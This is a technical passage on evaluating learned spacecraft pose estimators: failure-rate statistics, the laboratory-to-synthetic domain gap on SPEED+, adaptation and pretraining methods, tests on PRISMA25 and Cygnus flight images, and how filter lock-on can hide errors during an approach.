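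When failures do occur, the team should report an interval as well as a rate. Church and Nikolian's most accurate configuration flipped on 6 of the 2,791 sunlamp images, or 0.21%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.47%, or from about 1 flip in 1,270 images to 1 in 214. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing six or more flips, and if it were at the upper limit, a 2.5% chance of seeing six or fewer.

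Such small counts make estimators hard to rank. Four ways of running Church and Nikolian's largest network gave 8, 8, 6 and 4 flips on the same sunlamp images. Even if the version with 4 flips had corrected four errors made by a version with 8 and added none, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided in 1 comparison out of 8. A team that picked this version and reported its flip rate of 0.14% would probably understate the rate on new images.

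These calculations assume that each image is an independent trial, which frames from one approach are not. One of the two test runs by Rondao and colleagues lasts 332 seconds and contains about 3,320 frames, more than the 2,995 in the calculation above. But those frames all share one trajectory and one lighting arrangement, so a difficult view can affect hundreds of them, and an easy run might contain no difficult views.

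Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If each approach has $m$ frames and the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same approach is $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten approaches of 3,320 frames each give 33,200 images. With a correlation of just 0.1, they are worth about 100 independent trials, which without any failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Taking more frames per second would add almost nothing.

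The cautious alternative is to count each approach as a single trial. Two approaches without a failure then show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than 78% of approaches fail. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence takes 2,995 approaches without a failure, each with newly sampled starting positions, lighting and target motion. Calibration has the same weakness, and Chenni and colleagues note that the correlation between frames undermines an assumption behind their error bounds.

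Even the random poses in SPEED+ are not fully independent, because the photographs come from one mock-up, one camera and ten lamp arrangements. The interval of 0.08% to 0.47% therefore applies only to further images from that laboratory. It does not account for a second mock-up with differently wrinkled insulation, let alone a spacecraft in orbit. Training adds more variation, since Church and Nikolian's three runs of the same recipe differed by 0.3° in mean error on the sunlamp images.

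### Reporting by condition and by worst case

An overall failure rate depends on the mixture of images in the test set. Church and Nikolian's best configuration failed on 13 of the 9,531 laboratory images, or 0.14%. About 71% of those images have diffuse light, a share that wasn't chosen to match any mission. The failure rate for a servicer that spends most of its approach in direct sunlight should be closer to the rate for the sunlamp images. The team therefore has to report the failure rate for each condition separately, then weight the rates by how often each condition is expected to occur during the mission.

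*From Sim to 6DOF* shows that an estimator's average error can be far from its error under particular conditions. It sorts 11,000 simulated images of Seasat, all with the same blur, into 110 groups of about 100 by orientation. The overall mean rotation error is 8.3°, but the group means range from 3.1° to 26.9°. When the images are grouped by light direction instead, the means range from 2.9° to 38.3°. Among the orientation groups, errors are largest where the solar panels hide part of the body. Errors also tend to grow when the light comes from behind the satellite. A mission planner could use both findings to choose a better approach.

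Some of the variation between groups is due to chance. Errors within a group typically spread by about 23°, so the mean of 100 images is uncertain by about 2.3°. Group means of 8° and 10° are therefore not meaningfully different, but a mean of 38° clearly calls for investigation.

ECSS recommends this kind of test by subset, with extra images wherever a subset is too small. To show that fewer than 1% of estimates miss the accuracy limit, a team needs 299 images without a miss. Six sectors of Sun angle, five bands of distance and four types of background give 120 combinations, which require 35,880 images. Producing them is easy with a renderer but would take a long time in a laboratory, so the laboratory team has to concentrate on combinations where the estimator looks weak in simulation. An estimator that misses the limit on exactly 1% of images in every combination would still pass about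 six of the 120 tests by chance.

Within each condition, the team should also report gross errors separately from the average. When Church and Nikolian ran their largest network once per image, the mean rotation error on the sunlamp set was 1.84°, or 1.52° with flips excluded, so about six images out of 2,791 accounted for a sixth of the mean. Park and colleagues plot the share of images below each error level for five training runs with different random starts, which shows both the typical result and the rare large errors.

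The scoring rules also need to cover cases where the estimator gives no answer. The competition required a pose for every image, so when one of Park and colleagues' networks found too few keypoints, they entered a fixed dummy pose 5 m in front of the camera, which turned a missing estimate into a wrong one. A docking project should count missing and wrong estimates separately, because a servicer's navigation filter can coast through a missing estimate for a short time, but a wrong one may cause errors in its output.

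Finally, engineers should look at the individual failures. *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026) shows the best, median and worst examples from the synthetic validation, lightbox and sunlamp sets. These are more informative than an average, but they leave out all the other failures. Church and Nikolian had only 13 failures, so they could examine every one. The images were often nearly black or saturated with glare, and the network failed on one image in each laboratory set after all three training runs. When a failure persists through retraining, the cause is probably the image rather than an unlucky set of weights, so the engineers should check whether the camera could see a similar view during the planned approach.

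## Measuring and reducing the drop from synthetic to laboratory images

A rendered image comes with an exact pose, but someone has to measure the pose of a physical mock-up for each photograph. Errors in that measurement limit how precisely a laboratory test can score a pose estimator. How well the score can predict performance in flight depends partly on how realistic the mock-up and lamps are.

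### Photographing a mock-up

Park and colleagues took the SPEED+ photographs in TRON, a Stanford University testbed in an 8 × 3 × 3 m room. One robot arm, fixed to the floor, holds a half-scale mock-up of Tango. A second arm carries the camera and slides along a rail on the ceiling. A half-size target at 5 m looks the same size as the real one at 10 m, so a short room can represent longer distances. The team drew 10,000 random poses and converted each into commands for the two arms. The mock-up has mounting holes on opposite sides, so the operators can attach the arm to the other side when it would otherwise block the view.

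Twelve motion-tracking cameras locate infrared markers on the camera and the mock-up, and the robots' own position readings provide a second measurement. Neither gives the label directly. The label relates the mock-up's axes to the centre of the lens, and the markers sit somewhere else on both. In simplified form, the label is

$$T = (M_c A)^{-1} M_t B,$$

where $M_c$ and $M_t$ are the measured poses of the two mounts in the room, $A$ is the fixed offset from the camera's mount to its lens, and $B$ is the fixed offset from the other mount to the mock-up's axes. Calibration consists of finding $A$ and $B$, after which the team can label any number of photographs automatically.

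Park and colleagues report labels accurate to millimetres and a fraction of a degree at close range. But an error in a fixed offset affects every label, and its effect grows with distance. If $A$ is wrong by 0.1°, the labelled position is wrong by 1.75 cm at 10 m, or about 5 pixels for TRON's camera.

For the lightbox photographs, the team switched on one or two of ten diffuse panels around the walls and varied their brightness to represent light from the Earth at different altitudes. For the sunlamp photographs, they used an arc lamp with a curved mirror to produce a parallel beam with about the intensity and colour of sunlight. The lamp stood in only three positions, but the beam reached the mock-up from every side because the mock-up turned through all orientations.

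The University of Luxembourg's Zero-G Lab also uses robot arms. *Lessons from a Space Lab* (Pauly, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2022) describes how one arm holds a model CubeSat and another holds the lamp, so operators can change both the target's pose and the direction of the light. The paper also compares imaging equipment. Black velvet reflects 0.1% of the light that reaches it, while one black paint reflects 2.5%, enough to make empty space look grey next to a bright lamp. Lamp prices range from €10 for household reflectors to €30,810 for a solar simulator. A team scoring an estimator there would also need to establish the accuracy of the lab's pose labels, since TRON's error thresholds apply only to TRON.

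No standard exists for building such a laboratory. Pauly and colleagues reviewed six others and found different materials and lamps in each. The German Aerospace Center's EPOS uses a theatre spotlight, and ASTROS at the Georgia Institute of Technology projects views of the Earth onto a screen behind the target. Results reported for "direct sunlight" may therefore have been measured under different light in different laboratories. But because of these differences, photographs from a second laboratory can provide a more independent test than extra photographs from the first.

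A mock-up also differs from the spacecraft it represents. TRON's matches its design model to within 1.6 mm, equivalent to 3.2 mm at full scale, but it leaves out some details and its solar cells are printed vinyl. Park and D'Amico note that its materials reflect light differently from the real satellite's, and that the ageing of both camera and target in orbit is hard to reproduce on the ground. The markers and mounting holes visible in the photographs make the laboratory test harder, because they would be absent in orbit. The test is easier in another respect, because the SPEED+ renderings use the measured focal length of TRON's own camera. The test therefore does not cover what would happen if a flight camera's calibration shifted during launch.

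### How large the gap was

The cleanest way to measure the domain gap is to run the same trained weights on synthetic and laboratory images. Park and colleagues did this with three networks trained only on synthetic images. SPN chooses from a list of orientations, KRN outputs keypoint coordinates directly, and HigherHRNet outputs heatmaps. The table gives their mean rotation errors.

| Network | Synthetic | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
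|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 7.77° | 65.12° | 92.95° |
| KRN | 3.69° | 44.53° | 80.95° |
| HigherHRNet | 1.51° | 34.71° | 47.75° |

Guessing orientations at random would give a mean error of about 126°, so the worst of these results is close to random guessing. KRN's mean position error rose from 0.14 m on synthetic images to 14.64 m on sunlamp images, although the labelled distance from the camera to the spacecraft never exceeds about 10 m in the set. A limited number of wildly wrong estimates can produce a mean that large.

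HigherHRNet lost the least accuracy, even though the other two networks received perfectly cropped images. Park and colleagues take this as a hint that heatmaps are more robust to the domain gap. The three networks also differ in their internal design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using heatmaps.

Park and colleagues checked whether the laboratory images were too difficult in themselves by training KRN on some of them and testing it on others from the same set. Its mean error fell to 6.15° on lightbox and 5.33° on sunlamp, so the mismatch between training and test images had caused most of the original error. Sunlamp images were no harder than lightbox images once the network had trained on them, although Park and colleagues had already removed those with the worst glare. The training and test images also shared a mock-up and lamp positions, which made this test easier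 than one in a new laboratory.

A small set of photographs can hide the drop in performance. The 2019 competition had only 300 laboratory images for testing. Most teams did worse on them than on synthetic images, but three did better. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* suggests that the narrow range of poses in the photographs may explain why those three did better.

### Making the training images more varied

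The simplest remedy is to alter the finished synthetic images during training. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* introduced SPNv2, a network trained with five such changes: brightness and contrast adjustments, blur, noise, erased patches and artificial sun flare. Each had a 50% chance of being applied, so only about 1 image in 32 was left unaltered. The erased patches imitate parts lost in deep shadow. The developers restricted the patches and the flare to the box around the target, where they would be most disruptive.

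Style augmentation goes further by redrawing the image with a random texture. A separate network, trained on paintings, changes the surface pattern and tones but mostly keeps the outlines. Park and D'Amico cite experiments in which many image networks recognised objects largely by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Training on random textures pushes a network to rely more on shape. Two related methods are RandConv, which filters the image with random weights, and DeepAugment, which passes it through another network whose internal values have been randomly changed.

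All these changes rely on the assumptions that the label remains correct and that the real image will look like one more variation. The first assumption can fail if a change wipes out the features that determine the pose, and the second is difficult to check before flight. Park and D'Amico concede that randomisation makes it hard to give any assurance that the network will work on images from space.

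In an early test by Park and colleagues, style augmentation alone reduced KRN's mean error from 44.53° to 36.14° on lightbox images and from 80.95° to 62.85° on sunlamp images, which still left it unusable.

SPNv2 combined augmentation with multi-task training. Its encoder, the part of the network that converts an image into numerical features, feeds several smaller parts called heads. One head draws the box round the target and estimates the pose directly, one locates the keypoints, and one marks which pixels belong to the spacecraft. Training them together favours features useful for all these tasks, such as the target's shape, over features useful for only one. The assumption is that these features will also be common to renderings and photographs. Before any training on laboratory images, a large version of SPNv2 had mean rotation errors of about 8.0° on lightbox and 10.4° on sunlamp.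 Its training differed from the earlier networks' in several ways, so multi-task training accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Training with unlabelled laboratory images

The 2021 competition allowed teams to train on the laboratory photographs without their labels. TangoUnchained achieved the lowest mean rotation error on lightbox, 3.19°, and lava1302 achieved the lowest on sunlamp, 2.73°. Both teams trained on the unlabelled photographs, a process called unsupervised domain adaptation.

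One approach trains the encoder to give the network's later layers similar features for synthetic and real images. A small classifier is trained to distinguish the two types of image from these features, while the encoder is trained to make the classifier fail. The two winning teams used a version of this method that compared the network's predictions instead of its features.

Matching the features of synthetic and real images assumes that the two sets have similar contents. If one set mostly shows the front of the target and the other mostly the back, forcing their features to match could erase information about orientation. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* raises the similar objection that keypoints visible in a synthetic image may not be visible in the real ones. SPEED+ reduces this problem because its synthetic images cover the same range of poses as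 its photographs, but a mission whose target tumbled unexpectedly would not have this advantage.

Another approach makes synthetic images resemble the real ones before training. *Direct Regression and Geometric Recovery for Event-based Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) does this for an event camera with CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. CycleGAN copies the look of the test images and so needs access to them, unlike style augmentation, which chooses textures at random. The paper describes its system as free of real pose labels but "not target-data-free". A claim that a network trained without real labels therefore doesn't rule out the use of real images in training.

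A third option is self-training. The network estimates poses for the unlabelled photographs, and the developers train it on the more trustworthy estimates, called pseudo-labels, as if they were ground truth. The second-placed entry in both halves of the competition used pseudo-labels. The sunlamp winner, described in *Bridging the Domain Gap in Satellite Pose Estimation* (2022), added geometrical constraints. The keypoints on a rigid spacecraft must all fit a single pose, so a keypoint that fits badly is probably wrong and can be corrected before the next round of training. But a flipped orientation estimate for a nearly symmetric target can also fit the geometry well, and self-training could then teach the network to repeat the error with more confidence.

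Recent work combines these ideas or applies them to larger networks. Chenni and colleagues also developed a method that refines pseudo-labels and uses contrastive alignment, which trains the encoder to give similar features to images that should match and different features to the rest. *Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Spacecraft Pose Estimation across Domain Shift* (Bergia, Caracciolo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-training with a large pretrained encoder. According to Church and Nikolian, this method reduced the mean rotation error from 3.27° to 2.57° on lightbox and from 4.06° to 3.25° on sunlamp, measured on the 40% of photographs held out from adaptation. Testing on held-out photographs is more informative than testing on those used for adaptation, but both sets come from the same laboratory.

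A real servicer usually has no images to adapt to until rendezvous, and most adaptation methods also need the full synthetic training set and a powerful computer. SPNv2's refinement step avoids the second problem by changing only the settings that rescale values inside the network. For each pixel, the network gives a probability $p$ that the pixel belongs to the spacecraft, and the refinement reduces the average entropy

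$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

A pixel with $p = 0.6$ has an entropy of 0.67, and one with $p = 0.95$ has an entropy of 0.20. Reducing $H$ pushes the network's predictions towards 0 or 1, on the assumption that its initial predictions are usually right. After 4,096 unlabelled images, the mean rotation error had fallen to 5.58° on lightbox but only to 9.79° on sunlamp. The initial predictions may be wrong where glare hides the outline, which could be why the improvement on sunlamp was so small.

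### Training with a few labelled photographs

A project with its own mock-up can take labelled photographs before launch. In *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap*, Singh, Chenni and colleagues (2025) tested how much 250 or 500 such photographs help. They trained a small network on synthetic images alone, on labelled laboratory images alone, and on both, then tested it on held-out laboratory images. The table gives the mean rotation errors.

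| Training | Lightbox, 250 labels | Lightbox, 500 labels | Sunlamp, 250 labels | Sunlamp, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory images only | 34.48° | 29.48° | 27.41° | 15.17° |
| Synthetic, then laboratory | 17.30° | 13.05° | 20.97° | 11.06° |
| Both, with features aligned | 17.39° | 11.30° | 16.96° | 9.52° |
| Both, with the full method | 11.57° | 9.93° | 11.58° | 7.84° |

The network had errors of 65.94° and 76.05° when trained on synthetic images alone. The full method performed better with 250 labels than training on laboratory images alone did with 500.

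It works by adding a second keypoint head that knows whether each image is synthetic or real. If this head has a training error of $L_d$ and the ordinary head has $L_i$, the method minimises

$$L_i + \lambda (L_i - L_d),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the difference. If knowing the source of the image helps, $L_d$ is smaller than $L_i$, and training penalises the encoder for producing features whose meaning depends on the source. A separate classifier aligns the features, as in the unsupervised methods.

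The comparison within the table is useful, but the final errors are high. Even the best version has an average position error of about 7% of range. (The paper's table labels these values as percentages, but they are consistent with its pose scores only if they are fractions.) SPNv3 and EagerNet, described below, reached much lower errors without any laboratory labels, so it is unclear how much 500 labelled photographs would help a strong network. The method also assumes that the labelled photographs resemble the images the network will process later. Here, both the labelled photographs and the test images showed the same mock-up under the same lamps, whereas a flight project would go from laboratory photographs to images taken in orbit.

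### Larger encoders and better pretraining

Most of the recent progress has come from improving the encoder. Developers rarely train one from scratch. They start with weights trained on ordinary photographs, such as the million or so in ImageNet, and continue training on synthetic images of the spacecraft. This assumes that features learned from everyday objects, such as edges and corners under varied lighting, will carry over to a satellite. "Synthetic-only" training in this field therefore means that all the spacecraft images were synthetic, although the encoder was first trained on real photographs.

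While developing SPNv3, Park and D'Amico compared 31 networks trained with the same heavy augmentation. In the EfficientNet family, increasing the network size from 4.1 to 39.9 million parameters reduced the synthetic error only from 0.80° to 0.53°, but reduced the sunlamp error from 14.70° to 5.19°. Synthetic error was also a poor predictor of which network would do best on photographs. A reduced MobileNetV3 and HRFormer-S had similar synthetic errors of 1.00° and 0.94°, but their sunlamp errors were 19.43° and 10.60°.

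Another of their experiments shows how much pretraining matters. They took a small pretrained network and replaced its normalisation layers, which keep internal values in a stable range, with a different type. The mean sunlamp error over three runs rose from 13.9° to 23.2°. When they repeated the pretraining with the new layers in place, the error was 12.2°. That pretraining took over 100 hours on two graphics processors, though the network has only 4 million parameters.

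SPNv3 uses a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them. Park and D'Amico chose it partly because it runs quickly on a small computer. With better pretraining and larger input images, the version with 22.7 million parameters had errors of 3.04° on lightbox and 4.37° on sunlamp. Averaging three larger networks reduced the errors to 2.03° and 3.40°, without any laboratory images in training.

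EagerNet, by Ulmer, Durner and colleagues (2023), was already more accurate. For each pixel of the target, it predicts which point on the spacecraft the pixel shows and how large the error is likely to be. It then generates and refines several possible poses. It needs only an approximate 3D model. It won both categories in an extended round of the competition that ran to the end of 2022, with errors of 1.75° and 2.66°, again without training on laboratory images.

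Church and Nikolian (September 2026) kept SPNv3's overall design and replaced its encoder with DINOv3, a general vision network from Meta trained on unlabelled images. Their largest version has 840 million parameters. They froze the original weights and used LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 64 is the product of a 1,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 1,000 matrix, so it has 128,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

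The control experiments support the claim that both encoder size and adaptation matter. With the 300-million-parameter encoder frozen, 18.1% of lightbox and 29.2% of sunlamp images produced orientation flips, compared with less than 0.5% when it was adapted with LoRA. Increasing the encoder from 300 to 840 million parameters then reduced the mean rotation error from 1.90° to 1.34° on lightbox and from 2.26° to 1.84° on sunlamp. A small modern encoder with LoRA did worse than an older one of the same size with all its weights trained, so newer pretraining and LoRA don't guarantee an improvement by themselves.

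The next table follows the results from the competition onwards. All are for the full laboratory sets.

| Estimator | Laboratory images used in training | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained (2022) | Unlabelled | 3.19° | 4.30° |
| lava1302 (2022) | Unlabelled | 6.66° | 2.73° |
| SPNv2 | None | 8.0° | 10.4° |
| SPNv2 after refinement | Unlabelled | 5.58° | 9.79° |
| EagerNet (2023) | None | 1.75° | 2.66° |
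| SPNv3, three larger networks (2024) | None | 2.03° | 3.40° |
| DINOv3, 303 million parameters, self-trained (2026) | Unlabelled | 2.87° | 3.27° |
| DINOv3, 840 million parameters, one pass (2026) | None | 1.37° | 1.82° |
| DINOv3, 840 million parameters, twelve passes (2026) | None | 1.17° | 1.56° |

The self-trained DINOv3 row is Bergia and colleagues' result, and the last two rows are Church and Nikolian's. Both teams used the same 303-million-parameter encoder, but Church and Nikolian's errors after synthetic-only training were lower than Bergia and colleagues' even after self-training. Church and Nikolian used input images with twice the width and height, and adapted the encoder with LoRA. Their result suggests that improving synthetic training can reduce errors more than adapting to unlabelled photographs, which is encouraging for a mission that has no such photographs. But the teams'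 procedures differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### What the best result leaves out

Church and Nikolian's best configuration produced flips on 0.10% of lightbox images and 0.21% of sunlamp images. Those rates, and the mean errors of 1.17° and 1.56°, depend on three choices in the test.

Church and Nikolian tested on ground-truth crops, whereas the scores of EagerNet and the competition entries include mistakes in finding the target. The correct crop also supplies useful information about where the target is. Park and D'Amico say this should make position errors very small in such tests, so they mostly report rotation. A project should therefore repeat the test with its own detector before using the median position errors of 2.5 cm on lightbox and 3.4 cm on sunlamp in an error budget. Church and Nikolian enlarged and shifted the crops at random during training to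 make the network tolerate a misplaced box, but the reported score doesn't measure how well this works.

They also compared settings on the laboratory test images. Their check with alternate images suggests that the last few choices caused little bias, but it cannot remove the effect of earlier choices made using the whole set.

Finally, the best configuration makes twelve network passes per image, because it runs three separately trained networks on four rotated copies and combines their heatmaps. On the small processor board that Church and Nikolian tested, one network needs about 0.5 seconds for four copies at 32 W. Running all three in turn would take about 1.5 seconds, or 4.9 seconds in the board's 10 W mode, excluding the time to crop the image and solve for the pose. The sample requirement given earlier allows 0.5 seconds from exposure to filter. Only the single-pass version fits comfortably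 within that limit on this board, so the relevant errors are its 1.4° and 1.8° (both approximate).

Even the single-pass version appears to miss the sample accuracy limit of 1° for 99% of estimates marked valid. In one of Church and Nikolian's runs, the mean rotation error on sunlamp images was 1.52° after leaving out all flips. If 99% of those estimates had been within 1°, the mean could not have exceeded 1.29°, even if the rest were all just under 30° off. The true share above 1° is probably much larger than 1%, because few of the misses would be near 30°. The relaxed limit of 5° would be easier to meet, but under the error budget it uses up too much of the allowance at the docking port.

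### What a small error on one mock-up proves

The improvement on this mock-up is far too large to result from lucky selection. Mean errors fell from tens of degrees to less than two, close to the 0.5° to 1.6° that Park and D'Amico's networks reached on synthetic images. This shows that training on renderings can work for photographs of a physical object under harsh light, which the first SPEED+ results had left in serious doubt. It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to another target, camera and laboratory.

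The laboratory photographs have influenced how networks are designed and trained, even where no network trained on them. SPNv2's developers added artificial flare to imitate the sun lamp. Park and D'Amico note that some of EagerNet's augmentations were designed specifically for the laboratory images. SPNv3's designers compared dozens of networks on the lightbox and sunlamp sets, and Church and Nikolian started from the resulting design. Each step was a reasonable response to a known problem, but after several years the published methods are the ones that suit TRON's lamps and its particular model of Tango.

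A better test would be to fix the whole training recipe, then render a different satellite and photograph a mock-up of it in another laboratory. If the first score were again between 1° and 2°, the recipe would probably not depend on details of TRON. If it were 5°, some of the apparent progress would be specific to SPEED+. The first score matters most because the developers will start adjusting the recipe once they have seen it. A flight project has to produce images and perhaps a mock-up of its own target anyway, so it can run much of this test with little extra work, provided it records the recipe beforehand.

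Failure in the laboratory would still be strong evidence against using an estimator in flight, because the mock-up has nearly the right shape, the camera is calibrated and the organisers have removed some of the worst images. Success is weaker evidence in the estimator's favour, because flight can differ in ways the laboratory did not include. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* notes this limit on its own results, since a gap remains between both sets of photographs and images taken in space.

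## Testing on flight images and over whole approaches

Laboratory tests cannot show how an estimator handles the real target's materials, a camera that has been through a launch, or an approach in which each estimate affects the next view. Engineers can test the first two with photographs from orbit, but few of these have pose labels. To test the third, they have to run the estimator over whole approaches.

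### Twenty-five photographs of Tango

PRISMA25 contains 25 labelled photographs of the real Tango satellite, taken during the rendezvous phase of the PRISMA mission. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* credits the company OHB Sweden with supplying the images, but it doesn't explain how the reference poses were obtained or how accurate they are. The camera differs from the one used for SPEED+, so the set tests a change of camera as well as a change from mock-up to real spacecraft.

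The table gives mean rotation errors for networks trained only on synthetic images of Tango. "Extra augmentation" means style augmentation, DeepAugment and RandConv, the texture-changing methods described earlier.

| Network | Lightbox | Sunlamp | PRISMA25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRN | 44.53° | 80.95° | 86.04° |
| KRN with style augmentation | 36.14° | 62.85° | 20.57° |
| SPNv2, 12.0 million parameters | 6.48° | 11.07° | 5.20° |
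| SPNv2, 52.5 million parameters | 7.98° | 10.37° | 9.01° |
| Small vision transformer, no extra augmentation | 6.49° | 13.18° | 36.45° |
| Small vision transformer, all extra augmentation | 4.68° | 8.50° | 2.22° |
| SPNv3, 22.7 million parameters | 3.16° | 4.53° | 1.78° |

The last three rows are averages over three training runs by Park and D'Amico. The SPNv3 figures differ slightly from the 3.04° and 4.37° given earlier, apparently because they come from a different set of runs.

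The best networks did better on the flight images than on the laboratory ones. Flight images may be easier than those taken under TRON's harsh lamps, or these 25 may happen to be clear. The label errors also make the best scores hard to compare. Of the 31 networks that Park and D'Amico tested, 13 had mean errors between 1.88° and 2.50° on the flight images, although their errors on synthetic images were mostly well below 1°. If the reference poses are wrong by a degree or two, the flight images can't show which of these networks is more accurate.

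The 25 flight images are also too few to rank the weaker networks reliably, because a single 180° error adds 7.2° to the mean. EfficientNet-B0 averaged 8.61° with a standard deviation of 30.96°, about what one image 160° off and 24 images 2° off would produce. HRFormer-S had a moderate sunlamp error of 10.60° but the worst flight error, 37.88°. ResMLP-S24 had a sunlamp error of 18.65° but only 2.18° in flight. Laboratory error was therefore a poor guide to flight error for individual networks, at least on so few images.

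The effect of augmentation is less likely to be due to chance. Style augmentation alone reduced the small transformer's flight error from 36.45° to 2.40°, while its sunlamp error fell only from 13.18° to 9.80°. The higher flight error is what about five 180° errors among the 25 images would produce, and it varied by only 5.28° between training runs. Park and D'Amico still caution that the result has little statistical significance. Even zero flips in 25 images would show only that the flip rate is below about 11%, and that bound assumes the images are independent, which images from one rendezvous are not.

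The position errors are more worrying than the rotation errors, which look acceptable. Both versions of SPNv2 had a mean position error of 1.57 m on the flight images. Subtracting the rotation error from the pose score gives the position error as a share of distance. This is about 12.5% for both versions, more than ten times the 1% limit in the sample requirement. For the smaller version, the same calculation gives about 3% on lightbox images and 4% on sunlamp images.

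The network may not be the only cause. A wrong focal length for the flight camera would lengthen or shorten every estimated distance in proportion, and so would an error in the reference distances. Plotting each image's signed error against distance could help distinguish a constant scale error from scattered mistakes, but the published averages don't allow this. Park and D'Amico's later tests on PRISMA25 report only rotation, so they don't show whether better networks have solved the problem.

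### Photographs of Cygnus

In *Real-Time, Flight-Ready, Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Pose Estimation Using Monocular Imagery*, Black, Shankar and colleagues (2021) used a much larger flight set of 540 NASA photographs of the Cygnus cargo vehicle in orbit. Their estimator follows the usual keypoint chain, with 20 keypoints. They also rendered 20,000 images in Blender, at distances of 35 to 75 m, and used 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

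A person labelled the photographs by moving a 3D model over each image until it lined up with the spacecraft. Black and colleagues measured the error of this method by labelling synthetic images with known poses. The median error was 1.71° in rotation and 1.1% of distance in position. The labels are therefore too inaccurate for testing against limits of 1° and 1%, but accurate enough to reveal gross failures.

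| Result | Synthetic test images | Flight images |
|---|---|---|
| Median rotation error | 3.22° | 7.33° |
| Mean rotation error | 25.96° | 35.26° |
| Median position error, share of distance | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Crop contained the whole target box | 98% | 95% |

The median errors roughly doubled from synthetic to flight images. The means were much higher than the medians because a minority of estimates had very large errors, even on synthetic images. Another network rejected 16% of the flight estimates as unreliable. Excluding these reduced the mean position error from 112.83 m to 10.94 m, but the mean rotation error fell only to 29.88°.

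The remaining rotation error came mostly from Cygnus's barrel shape, since little except two logos distinguishes one side from the other. The 3D model was imperfect, and the network sometimes predicted the wrong side with high confidence. When Black and colleagues counted either orientation as correct, the mean error of the accepted estimates fell from 29.88° to 8.37°. If half-turn errors account for nearly all of that difference, about one in eight accepted estimates had the wrong side.

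Some missions could tolerate this. A servicer that only has to avoid hitting the barrel doesn't need to know which side carries the logo, but one that has to grip a fitting on one side does.

The photographs also differ from those a docking camera would take. Their fields of view range from 1.8° to 86.9°, so the set mixes close views with strongly magnified distant ones. The photographs are separate, and the set has no labelled image sequence of an approach. Black and colleagues say that testing the estimator together with a navigation filter would require labelled sequences from real proximity operations, which are even harder to obtain.

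### What has actually flown

PRISMA25 and the Cygnus tests used flight images, but the networks processed them afterwards on the ground. Neither test shows that a network has estimated a pose in orbit, let alone steered a spacecraft.

NASA's Seeker flew in September 2019 with a neural network running on board. Black and colleagues describe its software as a visual navigation system based on that network, but the network only drew a box around Cygnus, and it was right on about half of the flight images. A box gives a direction and at best a rough distance, so Seeker is a precedent for running a network in orbit, but not for estimating the orientation that a docking corridor depends on.

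The word "flight-ready" can also mislead. Black and colleagues use it for an estimator they tested on the same type of computer that flew on Seeker. With optimised software, the complete calculation took 152 milliseconds per image and drew 3.7 W on average. Park and D'Amico call SPNv3 flight-ready because of its laboratory accuracy and its speed on a small graphics processor, a relative of which has flown in low orbit. This evidence helps show that the computing is feasible, but a computer's flight record is not evidence that a network will be accurate if that network has never flown on it.

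Park and D'Amico name Astroscale's commercial mission ADRAS-J among those that need autonomous navigation around an unresponsive target. A successful approach by such a mission, or by a servicer from Starfish Space or Infinite Orbits, would support the case for learned pose estimation only if the operator disclosed whether a network estimated the full pose, whether its estimates controlled the thrusters or were only logged, and what errors an independent sensor measured. An approach that the operator describes as autonomous could still have depended on a lidar or a team on the ground.

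### Why accurate single images don't guarantee a safe approach

A filter cannot average out errors that repeat across similar views. If each estimate has a random error of 2° and all of them share an error of 1.5° caused by the same shadow, averaging 100 images reduces the random part to 0.2° but leaves the shared 1.5° unchanged. A filter that treats the images as independent will compute an uncertainty that is far too small.

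The filter can also lock on to a wrong pose. Filters commonly reject measurements that differ too much from their prediction. If the prediction and the measurement each have a standard deviation of 2°, their difference should have a standard deviation of about 2.8°, and a limit of three standard deviations rejects anything more than 8.5° away. This works well while the prediction is right. But if the filter's initial estimate of the target's orientation is wrong by half a turn, it rejects correct measurements and accepts those that have the same error.

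Tracking the target's motion doesn't necessarily reveal an error in its estimated orientation. If the estimate is always half a turn off about one of the target's principal axes (the axes about which it can spin steadily), the estimated target rotates in space at exactly the same rate as the real one and satisfies the same equations of motion. The filter's motion model therefore fits both orientations equally well, and only a visible feature, such as a logo or an antenna on one side, can show which is correct.

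The estimates also steer the camera. Let $\alpha$ be the servicer's true angle from the docking axis, and suppose the estimator reports

$$\hat{\alpha} = \alpha + e(\alpha), \qquad e(\alpha) = -2^\circ - 0.6\,\alpha.$$

On the axis, the error is 2°. The controller moves the servicer until the reported angle is zero, which happens when $0.4\,\alpha = 2^\circ$, so the servicer settles 5° from the axis while its software reports that it is on the axis. A test using images from the planned path would show a steady error of 2° and miss the 5° offset. If the slope of the error against the angle were below −1, the controller would push the servicer the wrong way.

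### Replaying a rendezvous with SHIRT

Replaying a recorded sequence through the estimator and the filter can reveal persistent errors and lock-on. SHIRT, which pairs rendered images with matching laboratory images, provides two such sequences of Tango. Each covers two orbits at an altitude of 700 km and contains 2,371 images, taken 5 seconds apart. In ROE1, the servicer stays a constant distance from the target along its orbit while the target turns about one axis. In ROE2, the servicer spirals towards the target, which turns about two axes.

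ROE1 is the harder test. The distance hardly changes and the same views repeat, so the filter has few chances to correct a repeated error.

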